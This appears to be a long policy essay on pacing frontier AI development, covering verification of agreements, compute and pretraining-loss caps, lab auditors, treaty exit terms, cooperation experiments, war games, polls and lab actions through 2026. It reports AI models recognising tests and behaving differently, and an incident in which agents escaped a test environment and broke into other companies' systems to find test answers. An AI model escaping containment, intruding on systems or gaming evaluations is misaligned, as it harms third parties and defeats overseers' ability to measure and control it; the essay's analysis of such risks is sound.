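*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to get past all of them. The layers include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but they acknowledge that some of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined attacker.

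Under a more drastic proposal, each country would hold a digital key that the others' AI chips need to run, and could shut the chips down by withholding it. This would make an agreement much easier to enforce, but it would also let a rival switch off a country's AI during a crisis. Few governments would accept that unless they feared AI more than they feared the rival.

Testing finished models comes closest to measuring the danger itself. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a lab may not try hard to bring out everything its model can do. The tests also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

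### Why a cap on computing power is not enough

Many proposals would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, because chips are easier to count than abilities. Figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) make such limits look weaker. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, and argues that the computing power used in training is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

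An H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A 100-day training run of $10^{26}$ operations would therefore need about 29,000 of these chips, fewer than one in 500 of the world's total at the end of 2025. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, about 3,200 chips could train an equally capable model two years later. A fixed cap on computing power would then allow much more powerful models each year, and a secret project would be easier to hide.

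*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that outsiders had also overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. They didn't need access to a military base to learn the true amount, but they had to wait for the company to announce it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, checks that don't need the other side's help are still poor.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about $10^{26}$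 operations with the newest methods. If that is right, a cap of $10^{25}$ would keep such models out of reach until algorithms became ten times as efficient, which would take about two years if efficiency tripled each year.

Anthropic now recommends a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs for laws that apply to large developers, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Computing power is still worth limiting, because labs need it for both experiments and final training runs. But a cap would have to fall regularly as algorithms improve, and each cut would need a new agreement.

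*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and restricting research on better algorithms. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so inspectors would need access to universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier labs. Restricting research would be even harder, because a new algorithm can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard.

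### Limiting how well a model predicts

Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested basing shared limits partly on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability $p$ to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$ for the tokens that actually appear, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. Pachocki expects major new abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70.

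Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so it avoids the main weakness of a cap on computing power. It misses what happens after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding successful attempts. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
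|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan worries that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the delay to find better ways of training.

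Loss is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If one lab's model treats a word as one token with a loss of 1.4 and another's splits it into two with an average loss of 0.7 per token, the second looks twice as good, even though both predict the word equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test documents.

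Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A lab could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test documents a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would need to read the lab's code and training data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a starting point, even though OpenAI did not say who would judge compliance.

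It is also unclear how loss relates to danger. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. If a limit based on loss had been agreed in 2025, models could have reached it years earlier than expected. Radar Digital reports that improvement in the models' measured capabilities has not sped up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

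### Auditors inside the labs

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each lab would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes basing a slowdown on that kind of breakdown of computing use. Each lab would log every job its chips run, and auditors would check the log. In the paper's example, a lab cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. Labs could keep earning money, which would make the limit easier to accept.

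Such a rule needs a definition of work that makes AI more capable. A safety team that teaches a model to follow instructions better may also make it more useful for research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work, because missing such work would be worse than including some harmless projects.

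Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against labs determined to cheat, but think extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's computing power, a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000, about twice as many as it would need for a 100-day training run of $10^{26}$ operations. An audit might therefore show that a lab had slowed down overall but miss a secret run large enough to produce a leading model.

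Coe and Vaynman also suggest outside auditors as a remedy, since a neutral inspector can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. In a recent, similar arrangement, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

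This might be enough for rival labs that trust METR. The US and Chinese governments would find it harder to agree on an auditor, because each would suspect the other of recruiting the auditor's staff as spies, as happened with the inspectors in Iraq. They might allow inspections of commercial data centres and keep military ones closed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap, because inspectors monitored reactors closely but had little access to military bases. The gap could be larger for AI, since a government could move chips to a closed site and train the forbidden model there.

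### How a limit would end

Rivals are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty could lapse. The treaties mostly set out how a single country could leave.

Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax a cap on training. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but labs could spend the wait preparing to speed up. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough. This addresses the real question more directly, but governments may disagree with the panel's verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for going further. Countries could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months'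 notice.

Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began catching up. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the Washington naval treaty, which gave its rivals time to plan new ships. A country leaving a cap on training might already have its chips and new algorithms ready. It could start a much larger training run the day its notice expired, and its rivals would have had four months to prepare to do the same.

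## Experiments, war games and surveys

Rivals have never tried a verified cap on AI training, so nobody has seen whether they would comply with one. Researchers have tested simpler versions of the choice in laboratory experiments with real money and in role-playing games about the future, and pollsters have asked the public what it wants. These methods can show whether danger makes people cooperate, but most of the people studied have never run an AI lab or a government.

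### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on what they called the collective-risk social dilemma. They divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing it. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

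| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Groups were more likely to succeed when disaster was more likely, which supports Sutskever. But even when the chance of disaster was 90%, half of the groups failed, most of them narrowly, although paying in full would have left them with five times as much on average as paying nothing. Each student did best if the others made up the shortfall, and in the groups that failed, too many students held back.

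AI researchers' estimates of the danger are nearer the bottom of the table. In a large 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. A 5% chance of extinction is far worse than a 10% chance of losing €40, so a low probability doesn't have to prevent cooperation. But cooperation would then depend on people taking the size of the loss seriously, since the odds alone may not frighten them.

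### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew that they needed exactly €120 to avert disaster. In 2012, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad a disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

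In the 2014 experiment, 500 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1, and every chip bought earned each member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The students first announced what they would contribute, then bought their chips at the same time. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a known range after the students had bought their chips.

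| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but every group suffered it when the range was only ten chips wider.

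This sharp change follows from what one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. Suppose the group has already bought enough chips to be inside the range. If the range is 10 chips wide, another chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. Adding the 5 cents makes €1.55, so the chip is worth its price of €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only 80 cents to its buyer, even though it is worth €8 to the whole group. With a loss of $X$, a chip price of $c$ and a payment of $b$ per chip, cooperation can hold only if the range is no wider than

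$$\frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8$$

The students face a stag hunt when the range is narrower and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider. Promises work in the stag hunt because a student who expects the others to give has good reason to give too. In the prisoner's dilemma, most students pledged in order to encourage others and then gave less themselves.

This is a serious problem for AI, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it. A lab can always tell itself that the next model is probably still safe. Fudenberg and Koh leave this problem out of their model of pacing, in which both firms always know how far they are from the safety threshold.

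Cooperation on AI may be harder than in the last row of the table, because Barrett and Dannenberg's students at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that all groups in a similar experiment succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most harm when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the cost fairly.

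Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, Sutskever could still be right. A worse disaster raises $X$, so people can tolerate more doubt about where the danger begins. For the range of 100 to 200, each student would have had to face a loss of at least €95 instead of €15. Greater fear of AI might therefore make up for a vague threshold. Better research on where the danger lies could also help, but only if it narrows the range enough. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, students kept more of their promises, but no group avoided the disaster.

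Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early warnings would be enough to protect the climate, since such warnings can be wrong or come too late. They recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which give countries a reason to cooperate wherever the threshold is.

### Does more danger slow a race?

Nobody in these experiments could win a prize by beating the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment in which The Anh Han and Elias Fernández Domingos added one. They analysed data from 338 people, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance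 of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only if the player won. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and a player who had chosen the unsafe option half the time faced half the maximum.

Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. A standard evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% between those two levels of risk. Players who were more willing to gamble in a separate task did not play less safely.

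The difference may be small partly because a little risk could win the race. If both players choose the safe option for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins and gets 110.4 points, with only a 10% chance of losing them even in the most dangerous version. The average in that version is still about 99 points, so both players have good reason to make at least one unsafe move. Labs that are almost level could face the same temptation.

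Players responded more to their rivals than to the danger. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next. Players also took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead.

Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should test them. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have behaved without a rival. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a lab that lost control of its AI could harm its rivals as well as itself. Milinski's students responded strongly to a danger they shared. Nobody seems to have combined a prize for the winner, a disaster that hits everyone and an unknown threshold in one experiment, although that would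 be the closest test of Sutskever's prediction.

Simulations with language models are cheaper than experiments with people, but their results are hard to interpret. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same two-player race. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

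These figures depend heavily on the instructions. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time if the prompt described its company's executive as cautious and 63% of the time if the executive liked risk. Pham and colleagues also tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races may therefore show how a model responds to a prompt but very little about what labs or governments would do.

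### How players of Intelligence Rising raced

War games give people more freedom than laboratory experiments. In the game Intelligence Rising, one team plays the US government, one plays China's, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep any of this secret. A facilitator then announces what happened, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Most games end when at least one team is ready to deploy AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final roll decides whether that AI is safe, and safety research done earlier in the game improves the odds.

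*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It gives few exact counts, but reports that the companies nearly always raced. The people playing companies often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it in private. Near the end of almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy its AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to wait.

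Players mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, then turned to the risk of catastrophe as the AI grew stronger. In almost every game, at least one team took up the cause of safety, sometimes halfway through. Many races also led to last-minute negotiations between the two governments. So far, this is close to what Sutskever predicts.

The negotiations usually failed because they started too late. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to build the AI jointly, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Stronger verification made cheating harder, but players rarely prioritised audits of the labs. Teams that did well had usually recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict checks.

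Fear of the rival also grew towards the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, often with cyberweapons, to stop it from deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that real governments would have reason to do the same. The facilitators noticed that even a careful leader provoked attacks, because the other side feared living permanently under the leader's values. They came to think a safety agreement would probably also have to guarantee that each government could survive and keep its own system after the other had built powerful AI. That guarantee would be very hard to enforce, since the winner could break it later.

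### How much can role-play prove?

Players in a war game risk nothing real, so a team can deploy dangerous AI on the last turn for a chance to win. Real executives might be more careful because they would have to live with the result. But pressure from investors and the money they would lose by waiting could also make them less careful.

The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to teach people about the risks of AI, and they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Facilitators had to judge what each free-form action achieved. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the impressions of three facilitators, who had all helped design the game and had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses.

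The players were unusual too. Most came from Europe and North America, even those playing Chinese leaders, and at least 39 games included someone who worked in AI or was training to. Players who already worried about AI risk still refused to delay, which is more surprising than if they had never thought about it, but they may have been acting as they imagined a ruthless company would. Their choices are better evidence of how informed Westerners expect a race to go than of how it would actually go.

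A war game may still change the minds of those who play it. In June 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top general, John Vessey, secretly took part in a game called Proud Prophet, which tested real war plans against the Soviet Union. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, a limited nuclear strike in the game escalated into a war that killed half a billion people, and officials afterwards dropped several ideas for fighting a limited nuclear war. Much of the record is still secret, so his account is hard to confirm.

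Sutskever thinks reading about powerful AI is no substitute for seeing it. The war game Proud Prophet suggests that leaders can learn from a simulated disaster, provided they play the game themselves. Nuclear planners had to learn this way because nobody had ever seen a war between two nuclear powers.

### Slowing down or staying ahead

In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's comparison of surveys (November 2026).

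These polls measure fear of the technology, not whether people would still want to slow down if China might get ahead. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, came closer to measuring that. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could have chosen it because they feared China.

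A 2025 Gallup survey found that about four in five Americans thought the government should keep rules for AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly. A similar share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These answers are consistent if people expect the United States to stay ahead while slowing down, but they conflict if a deal with China requires the leader to let its rival catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A better survey would ask whether people would accept a verified slowdown that left the two countries equally advanced in AI.

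The Chinese public seems much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was richer, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. People who like AI products may also fear superintelligence. Still, the results suggest that China's leaders face less public pressure to slow AI development than American leaders do. China's leaders also don't have to win competitive elections.

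### When protest moves governments

Public fear matters to Sutskever's prediction only if governments respond to it. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf used statistics and case studies to test how protest affected American nuclear policy. He found that peace movements had helped push the United States into arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Protest could work by threatening politicians with lost votes, strengthening members of the elite who already wanted talks, or giving officials new ideas and arguments.

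The nuclear freeze movement shows the power and limits of protest. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, under checks that each side could trust. On 12 June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York to support disarmament. The Reagan administration had taken office hostile to arms control, but it opened talks on long-range weapons later that month. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan rejected the freeze and continued to build new weapons, and the two countries did not agree on any cuts until after Gorbachev came to power.

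Protesters came closer to winning a real limit on weapons in the fight over missile defences. In the late 1960s the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents objected to living beside nuclear warheads, and scientists who thought the system would not work helped them organise. The government moved the planned sites away from the cities, but the revised programme survived the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The Soviets could see that Congress might not pay for a large system, which could have weakened the American bargaining position, but they were still worried enough about American technology to agree to the ABM Treaty in 1972.

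The residents feared an accident or an attack in their own neighbourhood and had a specific construction site to oppose. AI's opponents could find a similar target in data centres, although stopping one because of noise or electricity prices would only move the chips elsewhere. People who tell pollsters they fear extinction may still vote mainly on the economy, which would give politicians little reason to act. Knopf's second route, through elites, looks more promising for now, since more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 calling for an international effort to make pacing possible.

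Public fear can also push governments away from cooperation, as it did when Americans demanded more missiles after Sputnik. A Chinese AI breakthrough could have the same effect on voters who now say that AI is moving too fast. Protest is likely to be stronger in democracies. Critics of the nuclear freeze movement complained that it put far more pressure on Washington than on Moscow. Soviet authorities harassed a small independent peace group and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital in August 1982.

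## What the leading labs have done, 2023 to 2026

Sutskever predicted that rival AI companies would collaborate and that paranoia inside the labs would grow. By December 2026 both predictions had partly come true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a shared standards body, and senior people at all three had asked for ways to slow AI down. But there is no public evidence that any lab has delayed a model because of an agreement with a rival. All three released more powerful models in the three months after their chief executives backed a slowdown.

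### Early cooperation and its escape clauses

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would take part in such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Little of what they share becomes public, so outsiders can't judge how useful it is.

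In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company made a modest sacrifice by letting a competitor publish embarrassing findings about products it was selling.

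Anthropic and OpenAI remained business rivals. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking a rule against using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint tests.

Both companies had also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival lacked them. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed this if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed something similar if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce its decision, and check that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of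 severe harm.

This reasoning makes sense for one lab but is dangerous for the group. Suppose one lab releases a model without safeguards and creates a 5% chance of disaster. Each lab that follows adds only half a percentage point, since people who want to misuse AI already have the first model. Every follower can truthfully say it added little risk, and the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

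Anthropic later dropped a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, according to Quartz. The company blamed a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

### Mythos and the offer of a joint pause

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden security flaws. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and gave a group of companies early access so they could repair their software. The group included Google, which took part mainly as an owner of important software and not as a rival AI lab.

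Mythos also changed what Anthropic asked of governments. The company had mostly supported laws requiring labs to disclose their safety work, because politicians saw the AI of 2024 as an ordinary technology. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI's power and risks had since become "undeniable". He now wanted compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block dangerous ones, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

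This is close to what Sutskever described, because a demonstration of AI's power led a lab to ask for tighter limits on itself. But Amodei had feared catastrophic AI for years. Mythos seems to have changed his view of what politicians would accept more than his view of the danger.

On 4 June Anthropic also reversed the logic of the escape clauses, saying in a post that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading labs verifiably did the same. Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the post in response to how fast AI was speeding up AI research. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's software. In a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with AI as without it.

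Anthropic said a pause would be credible only if several well-funded labs in more than one country stopped on the same terms and each could check the others. It warned that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", because a lab that kept going could take the lead. In game theory terms, Anthropic claims to be playing a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. It worries that its rivals are playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do.

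Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer while those conditions were out of reach. Its investors were expecting growth. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and it filed confidentially for a stock market listing the same week as the post.

### OpenAI's agents escape from a test

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement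 before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible.

Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause that affected parts of the company's work on frontier models. OpenAI also shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

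In its safety policy, OpenAI has promised to stop development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. OpenAI judges for itself when this promise applies, as it does with its 2018 promise to help a rival.

The pause is the clearest case of a lab stopping some of its work out of alarm about its own AI. No other lab announced a matching pause, and OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after the disclosure.

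### More than 1,100 employees ask for a brake

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone.

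By the end of that day 1,134 people had signed, about a quarter of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The list is good evidence for Sutskever's prediction that fear would spread inside the labs, because it includes people who run the research as well as safety specialists. It is weaker evidence of restraint. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with someone else enforcing the pause.

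### A launch, a warning and a resignation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI that can help develop its own successors. On 8 September it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

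That same Tuesday Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

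Joe Benton, who had been on an Anthropic safety team, explained his own departure a few days later. He described safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their jobs if they quit. Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind, repeated Coxon's warning on 14 September. Coxon and Chughtai had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" weeks earlier.

Sutskever expects frightened staff to make a lab more careful. But if the most frightened people leave, the lab may become less careful, although a public resignation can pressure those who stay. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned.

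### Amodei's plan and the replies

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called on labs to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the whole internet. He thought one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In an interview, he called the speed of AI's progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*).

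ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) describes three main proposals. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic would start on its own, giving the evaluators desks, badges and laptops. The US government could exempt labs from competition law so that they could set safety standards together. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones so that foreign labs did not speed up while American labs slowed down.

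Altman quickly committed OpenAI to using outside evaluators, the only one of the three proposals that a lab can carry out without anyone else's consent. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis backed a slowdown too, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). None of the reported replies included a speed limit or a starting date.

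Musk's record is also a reason to be cautious about his support. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Giving outside evaluators access is a more serious commitment, because they may learn commercial secrets and report bad news. Anthropic gave METR extensive access that autumn, with limits on what METR could publish.

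On 23 September, Altman and Amodei promised the UN Security Council that they would slow down if safety required it. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," Altman said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He added that OpenAI was not locked in a race that prevented it from doing so again. This seems to conflict with the July statement that he said OpenAI had helped to word. If competition means a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone, he may not keep his promise in a close race. Otherwise, OpenAI could slow down now without waiting for an agreement. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models since their first calls to pace AI.

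### A standards body without a regulator

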